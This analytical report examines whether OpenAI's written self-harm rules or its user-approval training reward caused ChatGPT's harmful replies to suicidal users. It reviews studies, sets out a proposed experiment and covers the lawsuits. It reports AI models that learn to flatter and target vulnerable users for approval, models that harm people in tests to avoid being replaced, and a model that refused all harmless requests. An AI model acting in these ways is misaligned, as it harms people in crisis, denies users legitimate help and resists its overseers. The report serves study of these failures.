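Model size is probably not the main obstacle. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior increased in those models too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to be warmer made it less reliable. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in to users more readily than smaller ones. A larger model might also be better at recognizing vulnerable users, which could help it protect them or exploit them, depending on the reward.

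Simulated users are a more serious limitation. They rated replies according to a prompt, which gave training a clear signal, but real ratings are less informative. Chai asked its users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that Irvine and colleagues trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Someone in a crisis may also not rate a reply.

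Susceptible users are probably also rarer in ChatGPT's data. The 2% in the simulation was a share of users in therapy-style conversations, which are only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Even among the small share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent, only some would approve of a harmful reply. The targeting of susceptible users showed little sign of weakening when Williams and colleagues lowered their share below 2%, but a signal this rare could easily get lost among ratings of replies about recipes and computer code.

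However, a model may learn to endorse despair without ratings from suicidal users. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior consistently spread from one type of problem to others in the same setting, and often to different settings. This strengthens the earlier inference that general flattery can carry over to conversations about suicide.

The biggest unknown is how strongly OpenAI's training rewarded user approval. In Williams's basic experiment, user approval was the only reward, so the rule weight in the weighted sum was zero. OpenAI's reward also included safety signals, with undisclosed weights. The simulation shows the effect a reward for approval can have when nothing counteracts it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's ratings were strong enough to have that effect.

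Another reason for caution is that the o3 snapshots had no safety training and the Llama model had only general safety training, whereas OpenAI trains its models specifically on self-harm. That training may work best when a user asks directly for dangerous information. It may be less effective at preventing replies that agree with a sad user in kind words, because they look much like the supportive replies it is meant to teach.

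OpenAI could answer much of this question with a GPT-4o snapshot from before the April 2025 update. It could keep the self-harm training the same, add the thumbs-up reward at several weights, and test each resulting model on the same crisis conversations. If bad replies became more common as the weight increased, the reward would be a cause, and the results would also show how much weight it takes to do harm. To measure how the reward interacts with the written rules, OpenAI would have to vary both in the same experiment.

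## Experiments that change the written rules and leave the reward alone

The opposite experiment keeps the reward fixed and changes only the rules. Researchers train one model twice with the same reward signals, weighted the same way, but give the raters or graders a different rule text each time. If the two versions' replies differ by more than chance would produce, the rule text caused the difference. Researchers have seldom done this for self-harm, although several training methods now make it practical.

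### Rules as yes-or-no checks

Rule-based rewards, which Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI, suit this experiment because the rules have their own term in the reward. For a prompt *p* and a reply *c*, the total reward is

*R*(*p*, *c*) = *M*(*p*, *c*) + Σ *w*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*p*, *c*)

*M* is the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments was trained only on raters' judgments of helpfulness. Each *φ* is the grader's estimate for one true-or-false statement, and *w* is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies of known quality to each prompt. The fitting procedure penalized every pair in which the better reply did not score at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so trying a new rule takes little time until the chatbot has to be retrained.

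The example policy in the paper divides messages about self-harm into three groups. The model should comply with neutral or fictional requests, such as one for a story whose main character dies by suicide. It should give a "soft refusal" to users who express a wish to harm themselves and to those who ask for instructions. The reply must acknowledge the user's emotional state and gently encourage them to seek professional help. Ideally, it should not prescribe solutions or list resources, and the researchers marked down a sample reply for giving a US hotline. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, however, includes the US number 988 in its examples of good answers. A grader could therefore reward or penalize a reply for giving the same hotline, depending on which document it applied.

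Human evaluators compared three large models. The one trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content 93.6% of the time and answered 98.1% of harmless requests. The one trained with safety ratings from human labelers avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The one trained with rule-based rewards scored about 97% on both measures. However, the final set of prompts the evaluators used included none that called for a soft refusal, so these figures do not cover responses to suicidal users.

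The ablations are more useful for separating rules from rewards.

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied hand-set rule weights by 10 | Flat refusals in the ideal style | 2.9% → 67.5% |
| Replaced the smallest grader with the largest | Self-harm comparisons in which the reward favored a worse reply over the ideal one | 23.2% → 0.5% |
| Added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data | Flat refusals in the ideal style | 0% → 75.2% |

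The first two ablations kept the written policy fixed. They show that a model can follow a rule far less often because the rule's weight is too low, and that a poor grader can reward the wrong replies even under a good rule. The third ablation comes closest to a real rule update. It made the model safer and reduced needless refusals, but the researchers added new rules and a new way of enforcing them at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wording.

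Early in the same project, flawed rating data caused a failure that an outsider might have blamed on an overcautious policy. The first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test, even though the policy required it to comply. Only a third of the rating data for harmless requests included a refusal with a low score, so the reward model had not learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers added more low-scoring refusals without changing the policy, and the next model no longer refused everything.

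### Reasoning over the policy text

Deliberative alignment makes the rules even easier to swap, because replacing the policy document would change both the training examples and the reward model's standard without retraining human raters.

OpenAI has not published an experiment that swaps the written rules and leaves the reward alone. It compared its reasoning model o1 with GPT-4o and found o1 much safer, but the two models differ in many ways besides how they learned the policy. OpenAI developed o1's method of learning the policy for its o-series models, so if the February 2025 rules reached Adam Raine's GPT-4o through training, they probably did so through ratings and example replies.

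Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method to open models. Seven teacher models reasoned about a safety policy before replying. Six smaller student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, learned to imitate both the reasoning and the replies, giving 42 teacher-student pairs. Under the policy's section on self-harm, the model should refuse to give instructions for self-harm, respond with compassion, and suggest helplines and professional support.

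Every student model learned from the same policy, but some became much safer than others. A larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. In a test with repeated attempts to get around refusals, the training cut the attack success rate from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced some of the remaining unsafe replies to the base model, the student as it was before this training. The trained student's word probabilities differed less from the base model's, on average, for unsafe replies than for safe ones. Its internal representations of unsafe replies also resembled the base model's more closely.

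They then used this to filter replies. The student wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the filter chose the one whose representation least resembled the base model's. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the filter reduced successful attacks by 28%, 31% and 35%, while choosing one of the eight at random had almost no effect. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the filter's reductions were 22%, 35% and 48%.

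These percentages measure how well the filter works, not how much of the unsafe behavior the base model caused, because an unsafe reply may resemble the base model's output for some other reason. The study also never varied the policy, so it can't separate the base model's effect from that of the rules. Only 3.6% of the training prompts were about self-harm. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn to reason about a policy and keep some of the base model's behavior, which is one way a chatbot could break a ban that its company never loosened.

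### Swapping one rule text for another

The closest published experiment to the one needed here is by Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mental-health conversations. One copy used vague principles such as "Ensure access to critical resources", and the other used specific ones, including an instruction to give the 988 crisis line. Each copy criticized and revised its own replies under its principles, then judged pairs of replies by the same principles to produce the preference data. The training procedure was the same for both, so the main difference was the wording of the principles.

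Trained evaluators scored the replies to 100 mental-health questions against five guidelines, each on a scale of 1 to 10. The "mixed" model had two specific principles and two vague ones.

| Model | Consistent response in critical situations | Crisis resources | Total out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added principles | 1.06 | 1.13 | 13.74 |
| Vague principles | 1.78 | 1.58 | 18.29 |
| Mixed principles | 1.25 | 2.23 | 19.45 |
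| Specific principles | 2.69 | 2.91 | 24.08 |

Specific wording added 5.79 points to the total. Making just two sentences vague again, the principles on professional help and crisis resources, removed 4.63 of those points, or 80%. This result is the best direct evidence that rule wording can change a model's replies to people in distress.

But the evidence is thin. Lyu and colleagues report one score per model, with no margins of error. The mixed model did worse in critical situations than the model with only vague principles, which suggests that chance played a part. The evaluators also scored replies on whether they provided crisis resources, which the specific principles required. Even the best model scored below 3 out of 10 on both crisis measures. The study also compared clear and vague guidance toward the same goal, whereas the Raines allege that OpenAI replaced the goal of refusing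 with the goal of staying in the conversation.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's largest dialogue models could learn to be broadly harmless from a single written principle, though more detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms. A general principle may therefore prevent most bad replies without giving a model clear guidance on a particular one, such as whether to keep talking after a refusal.

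Explaining the reasons for a rule can also affect how a model behaves. Li and colleagues, who had shown that different specs could give models different values, also compared three specs with the same five core rules. Their tests put a model in charge of a company's email and gave it reasons to harm people to avoid being replaced. With the rules alone, one model misused its own safety policy to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding explanations cut this to 2%, while a spec of the same length with detailed subrules instead cut it to 12%. The researchers trained each version with four random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, so the result is less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

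Such effects mostly faded in OpenAI's study, which trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. The two copies ended up with about the same scores on most chat tests, including one for compliance with the Model Spec. Both studies can be right, because Li and colleagues taught a model its own rules and then trained it on examples of following them, whereas OpenAI used fictional scenarios and then trained the model on mathematics and coding. An experiment on self-harm rules should therefore test the model after all its training, because later stages may erase an early effect.

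### Rules that pull in different directions

The Raines' lawyers argue that "never quit the conversation" clashes with "do not encourage self-harm". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied whether such clashes are associated with bad behavior by generating more than 410,000 requests that put two values in conflict. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the request's disagreement score.

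The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three AI judges. All five models broke the spec on 0.7% of the requests where they agreed most, compared with 9.7% where they disagreed most. The researchers read the flagged cases and found contradictions and vague wording in the spec. Sometimes a helpful answer risked breaking a safety rule, while a refusal broke the instruction to assume best intentions.

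The judges also disagreed, with each pair reaching the same verdict between 68% and 77% of the time. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail a reply, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%. Changing the spec could therefore alter a measured failure rate partly by changing how judges read the spec.

Zhang and colleagues did not rewrite a clause and retrain a model, so they can't show that the wording caused the violations. A difficult request may make models both disagree and fail, however well the company writes its rules. The generators also declined to write many of the riskiest requests, so the test has gaps where safety matters most.

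The findings from Zhang's team only partly support the Raines' argument. The team tested single requests, but the two clauses in the lawsuit become hard to follow together only over many messages. The team's examples are closer to the conflict between assuming good intentions and preventing harm, and Adam's exchange about building a character may be an example of that conflict.

Their method could still test the lawyers' claim. Researchers would write long conversations in which a user keeps asking for self-harm methods after each refusal, then compare several models trained on the same spec. If some models kept refusing while others gave in or tried to end the conversation, the two clauses might leave too much to interpretation. To show that the clause against quitting caused the failures, they would also have to delete it, retrain the models and find that fewer of them gave in.

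### What low adherence implies

A written rule can't directly explain a reply that violates it, so it matters how often models follow their specs. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For the main measure, a company's model answered prompts about its own rules, and a model from the same company judged the answers. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers deliberately included prompts likely to produce violations, so ordinary compliance may be higher.

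A rule change can still do a good deal of harm when a model follows its rules only 76% of the time, even though many bad replies would then be failures to follow the rules. Suppose there are only two ways to answer a message, the old rule requires one and the new rule requires the other, and the model follows whichever rule it has 76% of the time. Changing the rule raises the share of the second answer from 24% to 76%, a shift of 52 percentage points. The shift would be 100 points with perfect adherence and zero with 50% adherence.

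Low adherence can also be a sign of a bad rule. Most of the models scored poorly on OpenAI's clause about preventing imminent harm. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that the models had lost points for giving CPR instructions. These instructions might save a life, but they broke the clause because it calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. A company that trained its model harder on this wording could raise the model's score while making it less useful in an emergency.

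Each clause therefore needs its own analysis, and SpecEval's 20 prompts per clause are too few for that. A model that complies 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 prompts.

### The missing four-way experiment

No published experiment appears to have swapped one version of OpenAI's rules for another and measured the effect on replies about self-harm. Outsiders could run one on an open model. OpenAI dedicated the February 2025 text to the public domain, so anyone may copy it, edit it and train on it. Researchers would train the same starting model in four ways:

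| | Standard reward | Reward with user approval added |
|---|---|---|
| **2022-style rules** | A | B |
| **February 2025 rules** | C | D |

The starting model should be a snapshot from before safety training, since a released chatbot has already learned another developer's rules. Because the 2022 page doesn't cover disclosures of suicidal thoughts, the researchers would have to decide how to interpret it. The obvious interpretation is the flat refusal that the Raines want OpenAI to restore. Two more models could use the February text, one with the words "never change or quit the conversation" and one without, to separate the disputed clause's effect from that of the documents' other differences.

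The same nominal weight can give two rule texts different amounts of influence on training. Suppose rule scores range from 0.4 to 0.6 under the 2022 text and from 0 to 1 under the February text. The February rules would then have five times as much influence. To keep the reward fixed, the researchers should put both sets of scores on a common scale, using the same sample of replies, before they apply the weight. They should not refit the weights for each text, as Mu's method normally would, because that would change the reward along with the rules.

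Simulated users would supply the approval reward by rating the replies, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A small share of these users should approve of replies that affirm their despair. Testing several weights for this reward would be better than testing one, because a very strong approval signal would overwhelm any rules.

The test conversations need many turns and a simulated user who responds to what the model says. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) offers a starting point, with 2,160 crisis scenarios that draw on real cases and develop in stages. Among the replies about suicide that clearly affected the situation, 34.1% made it worse, so the scenarios are hard enough to show either improvement or decline.

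Clinicians should grade each reply for harm without knowing which model wrote it and without using either rule text as the standard. They should score each kind of failure separately. Clinicians can't read every conversation, but an automated judge could grade the rest once they have checked its grades on a sample. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that on VERA-MH, a crisis test, clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 and an automated judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

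The results should include failures per reply and failures per conversation, since a rule against quitting may raise only the second.

If the letters stand for the four failure rates, the interaction is

*I* = (*D* − *C*) − (*B* − *A*)

The interaction is the extra harm that the approval reward causes under the February rules, compared with the harm it causes under the older ones. Because the estimate combines four uncertain failure rates, it needs more training runs than a comparison of two cells. If failure rates have a standard deviation of σ across seeds and each cell has *n* seeds, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√*n*. With σ at 3 percentage points (an invented figure) and five seeds per cell, that is 2.7 points. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 7.5 points, so it would probably detect the 10-point interaction in the earlier invented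 table. Detecting 5 points would take about 12 seeds per cell, or 48 trained models. Testing each model on more conversations can't replace these runs, because it doesn't average out the random differences between training runs.

### Putting the rules in a prompt

A faster test is to put each version of the rules in the system prompt of one existing model and compare the replies. This needs no training, and a small team could run thousands of conversations in a few days. A large difference would show that the wording can affect behavior and would help researchers choose which clauses to train on.

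A small difference would prove much less, because the model has already learned other rules and habits that may override the prompt. It may also overlook one clause in a long document, or lose track of it as a conversation grows. OpenAI's models pose a special problem. Under the February text, they are supposed to follow the version they were trained on unless a platform-level instruction overrides it, and outside developers can't give instructions at that level.

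A prompt test also bypasses the training process that the dispute is about. During training, raters can misread a rule, graders can reward the wrong reply, and an approval signal can conflict with the rules. A prompt test includes none of this, so it can compare two texts but can't measure how either one interacts with a training reward.

### Which results would favor which explanation

The four failure rates could form several patterns.

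| Pattern | What it favors |
|---|---|
| C is higher than A, and D is higher than B by a similar amount | The February rules as a cause |
| B is higher than A, and D is higher than C by a similar amount | The approval reward as a cause |
| D is much higher than A, B and C, which are similar | The two changes in combination |
| C is lower than A, and D is lower than B | The February rules as a protection |
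| All four are high | The starting model, or weak training on both texts |
| All four are low | Something the experiment left out, such as memory or a much longer conversation |

If the results are mixed, the kind of failure would help to interpret them. If the February rules lengthened conversations but left the failure rate per reply unchanged, the clause against quitting would be the likely cause, and comparing models trained with and without it could confirm this. If the approval reward mainly increased endorsement of suicidal thoughts under both rule texts, rewriting the spec would be a poor remedy.

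An effect in an open model would show that these rules can cause self-harm failures. The size of that effect would not apply to GPT-4o, because researchers would have to guess OpenAI's reward weights.

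## What only a company's internal records can show

OpenAI's staff could answer many questions that outside researchers can't, because they wrote the raters' instructions, built the training reward and chose which versions of ChatGPT to release. The records of those decisions are mostly private.

### The missing records

| Internal record | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions to raters and automated graders, with dates | When did the working rules on self-harm change, and did they ever require a flat refusal after a disclosure? |
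| Signals in the training reward and their weights, for each model version | Did user approval gain influence over the safety signals? |
| Ablations and other test models | Which change made replies worse, and did it do so alone? |
| Spec version used to train each model | Could the February 2025 text have affected Adam Raine at all? |
| System prompts, with dates | Did replies change without any retraining? |
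| Launch-decision documents | What did staff know about the risks when they released a model? |
| Results of trials on users | Did the versions that people liked or returned to also answer suicidal users worse? |

A dated instruction sheet from 2023 could help settle the dispute between OpenAI and the Raines' lawyers over whether ChatGPT then had to refuse after a disclosure.

Raters don't always follow the instruction sheet, though, so an investigator would also want their rankings. Suppose raters preferred a warm reply to a refusal in 30% of comparisons before a revision and 80% after it (invented figures). That would show that the new rule had reached the training data. If the share was already 80% before the revision, the revision changed little.

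Launch documents are better evidence of what people at the company knew than of what caused the problem. A message warning that a new version flatters people shows that its author saw a problem, but the author may have been wrong about its cause.

The most valuable records may be the candidate models that OpenAI built for the April 2025 update. Some of them could fill the hidden cells of the two-by-two table. If the company kept them, it can still run them on conversations with suicidal users.

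### Scoring the original replies again

OpenAI could also work backward from a harmful reply. It would take the reply from the chat logs, write a safe alternative to the same message, and score both with the reward that trained that version of GPT-4o. In the weighted sum from earlier, three results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Weights | Harmful reply | Safe reply | Likely cause |
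|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 2, rules 1 | 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9 | The reward, because preference outweighed a low rule score |
| Both 1 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | The rules, or a grader that misread them |
| Both 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | Something else, because the reward favored the safe reply |

After the first result, the investigator would repeat the calculation with the previous version's weights to see whether the safe reply used to score higher. After the second, the investigator would compare the grader's decision with the rule text, then score the replies under the older text. The third result would suggest that the model had not learned to apply its training to this kind of conversation, or that a system prompt or stored memory had interfered.

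A reward model is less reliable on conversations unlike those in its training data, and Adam's use of ChatGPT was unusually heavy. The scores could therefore help the company choose which models to retrain and test, but they could not replace an ablation.

### One motive for both changes

Suppose a company wants more people to use its chatbot every day. Its policy staff rewrite the self-harm rules so that the chatbot stays in the conversation, and in the same quarter its training staff give user approval more weight in the training reward. Suicidal users then have longer conversations and get more agreeable replies. A lawyer later finds a message in which an executive says the company needs people coming back daily.

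The message explains why the company would have loosened its rules, but it explains the new reward just as well. How far a piece of evidence should move an investigator depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | reward caused it) / P(evidence | rules caused it)

If the investigator starts at even odds and expects to find such a message 90% of the time under either explanation, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds stay even. Suppose the company also kept a test model with the old rules and the new reward, and that model fails often. If that result is 80% likely when the reward was the main cause and 20% likely when the rules were, the ratio is 4, and the probability that the reward was the main cause rises from 50% to 80%.

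A shared motive can also make a harmless change look like a cause. If the new reward caused all the harm in this example, the rule change would still come just before the harm, because the company made both changes for the same reason. Public evidence about dates, longer conversations and commercial pressure would look the same whether or not the rule change contributed.

This limits what the newer lawsuits add. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over Alice Carrier's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage engagement and to flatter users so that they would stay. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued on 14 October 2026 cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users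 dependent. Proof of that motive would matter greatly in judging how much OpenAI is to blame, but it would not show which change affected the replies.

One of the October cases bears on a different rival explanation, that the user had long been suicidal. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. He died by suicide after about three months of conversations in which, the lawyers allege, ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. They say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is accurate, OpenAI could not attribute his death to long-standing suicidal thoughts, as it does Adam's. The case would still not show whether the rules, the reward or something else made ChatGPT respond as it did.

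Florida sued earlier, on 1 June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and plead everything else "upon information and belief". This is normal at the start of a lawsuit, but it makes the complaint weak evidence about how OpenAI trained its models. The complaint may still help with finding the records, because the lawyers identify the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as the publisher of the Model Spec and a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, as responsible for developing ChatGPT. They also allege that Sam Altman personally chose which features went into production. If they are right, requests about rules, training and launches may have to go to different parts of the company.

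### OpenAI's defense in the Raine case

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, Bloomberg Law reports. The company relied mainly on his earlier suicidal thoughts and on its count of more than 100 referrals to crisis resources and trusted people. It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

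OpenAI also argued that the way Adam Raine used ChatGPT may have caused his death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI questioned whether anyone can attribute his death to any "cause".

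Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Neither position does much to show whether rules or rewards caused the failures. More than 100 referrals would be consistent with rules that required them, but also with a model that gave a hotline number and then went back to agreeing with the user. Edelson's phrase is accurate only if "programmed" covers everything OpenAI did in training, because the most serious replies broke the published rules. ChatGPT's training rewards may have taught it to give those replies, but testing that would require records other than the rules.

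Internal records could also help test the misuse argument. If they showed that OpenAI had tested how its models responded to teenagers who described a dangerous request as fiction, it would be hard to call that use unforeseeable.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. In December the company added that the Raines wanted only part of them sealed. Full transcripts would let others check the number and timing of the referrals, but they would not contain the reward weights or the raters' instructions.

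### The state of the litigation

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the Raine case with 11 other cases about harm linked to ChatGPT (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred new motions about discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The lawyers still had to try to resolve existing document disputes among themselves.

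OpenAI commented on the coordination later that month in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It asked people to reserve judgment while the facts emerged in court and acknowledged that court processes can be lengthy and sometimes opaque.

By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge of the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together without undue delay. Both orders deal with managing the cases and decide nothing about OpenAI's rules or rewards. Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join the same proceeding.

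In the petition for coordination that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would involve questioning at least 20 OpenAI staff and 15 experts, and collecting terabytes of records. They also expected complex protective orders, which restrict who may see confidential material. A court could therefore compel OpenAI to produce its reward weights without the public learning them.

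The petitioners emphasized that all eight cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and called it the same version of the product. That helps them argue for a single proceeding. But if every user talked to a model with the same rules and the same reward, the cases can't show what would have happened if only the rules or only the reward had changed, however many cases there are. A case from early 2024, or one involving a later model, would allow a better comparison.

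The petition also lists the alleged defects together, including heightened sycophancy, an insistence on continuing conversations, persistent memory and round-the-clock availability. Sycophancy could come from a training reward and the insistence on continuing from a rule, while memory and availability are product features. An investigator would need to separate these, although the plaintiffs' lawyers don't need to in a petition.

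Other cases may produce useful records first. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A separate state case concerns Soelberg's killing of his mother. Seeborg found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, so OpenAI has to defend its design in both.

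Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright dispute internal messages and emails, some of them about its training process. OpenAI had argued that the documents were confidential legal advice, but Wang disagreed about most of them. The order shows that courts will not protect staff discussions of training simply because OpenAI wants them kept private, but it concerned copying books and news articles, so it does not establish that the Raines will get records about self-harm.

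### What the plaintiffs have to prove

California law generally does not require plaintiffs to identify a single cause. The state's standard jury instructions ask whether the defendant's conduct, or the product's defect, was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. Conduct usually does not count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

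If the jury treats the rule change and the reward change as one design, it can compare the chatbot that OpenAI released with one that had neither change, which helps the Raines. In the earlier table, failures rose from 5% to 25%, so 20 of every 25 failures, or 80%, would not have happened without the two changes, assuming again that neither change also prevented failures.

If the rule change and the reward change would each have been enough to produce a particular reply, OpenAI could argue that neither caused it, because the other would have produced it anyway. Since OpenAI made both changes, a jury could reasonably ask what would have happened without either.

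The plaintiffs must show that the design was defective. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one of the Raines' theories, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could apply that test to ChatGPT's replies without knowing how the training reward worked.

California's second test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI might then want to disclose records such as tests showing that staying in the conversation helps more suicidal users than it harms. The risk-benefit test would apply only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product, which OpenAI can dispute.

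Separating the causes may still affect the outcome. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that courts in recent software cases have asked whether particular features work like parts of an ordinary product, such as safety mechanisms, rather than whether software in general is a product. A plaintiff who blames one feature therefore has to connect it to the injury. If the Raines blamed only the clause against quitting, OpenAI could point to replies that broke the self-harm ban and argue that something else was responsible. The Raines would be safer presenting the clause, the weak enforcement of the ban and any reward for agreement as parts of one design.

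The right remedy also depends on the cause. Florida wants the court to forbid OpenAI's alleged practices, so its lawyers would need to know which practices to name.

These arguments remain largely untested. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the Raine court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed the family a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. In a similar federal case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a judge allowed claims about defective design and missing warnings to proceed, but the parties settled before the court decided them. The Raine case could also settle before a jury considers the cause, though Chambers points out that companies may have to disclose design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments well before a trial.

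### Disclosure without a lawsuit

Companies could publish some of this evidence voluntarily. Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, proposes that developers report a test result for each behavior in their spec, or explain why they have none, and keep reporting after release. For serious violations, they would describe what happened, how they investigated it and what they changed. Such reports would help most if they covered failures as they occurred. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update identified a specific new reward, which a table of scores could not have done.

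Chan also proposes that developers explain how the spec shapes their training data and how often they update it. This could narrow down when a new rule reached a model. He suggests that a company's hardware could produce a signed record proving that the system prompt in use matches the published one. Outside testers could then rule out hidden prompt changes, although Chan warns that this might slow the model down.

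These proposals would reveal more about rules than about rewards. The developer would report how often replies comply with the spec and how it enforces compliance. It would not necessarily report how heavily it rewards user approval, which is a separate signal. If compliance on self-harm fell from 95% to 85%, readers would know something had gone wrong but might not learn what had outweighed the rules.

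Chan also concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify a company's figures, which could be mistaken or misleading. He adds that the difference between 95% and 98% compliance may mean little, and that different companies' scores may not be comparable. He also worries that pressure to report good scores could make specs worse, because a company might word a difficult rule more vaguely or leave it out. For example, a company could raise its score by replacing a rule that requires a crisis line in every reply to a suicidal disclosure with a much easier one that asks the model to encourage support "when appropriate".

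Chan explains that Measure 7.1 of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires providers to submit their model specs to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Providers may also have to document how well their models follow the parts of the spec that relate to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. He thinks this documentation duty probably does not cover behavior unrelated to those risks. It might cover a chatbot that manipulated a lonely user into cutting off friends, but it might not cover a failure to mention a crisis line. OpenAI's submission of its spec would also add little, because the company already publishes its Model Spec.

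U.S. regulators have asked more directly about engagement. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots that act as companions affect children, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company and Meta, to provide information. Its questions covered how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. A regulator with answers from several companies could look for pairs that had similar rules but different training rewards, which is not possible in a lawsuit against OpenAI alone. The companies would still differ in many other ways, and the commission does not have to publish everything it receives.

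### Why companies keep these records private

Chan gives two reasons why a company might withhold such details. Training methods make a model more useful, so publishing them could help competitors. Attackers could also exploit details of the safeguards, for instance by using a list of monitoring metrics to get around a safety filter. Privacy is a third reason when users' conversations are involved, and OpenAI cited it for filing Adam's chats under seal.

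Companies have much stronger reasons to keep some records secret than others. The exact wording that triggers a current self-harm filter should stay secret, because someone could use it to obtain dangerous information. The general instructions that raters followed in 2023 are less sensitive, and OpenAI published part of its 2022 guidelines without apparent harm. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so competitors would gain less from that model's reward design than from a current model's.

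Much of the useful information would also remain after heavy redaction. Chan suggests that a public document could omit details that a government customer receives in full. Similarly, a company could keep its reward formula private but disclose that user approval accounted for 10% of the variation in total reward in one version and 30% in a later one (invented figures). Outsiders would learn more about the two causes from that comparison and the date raters began using a new self-harm rule than from another internal message about the importance of engagement.
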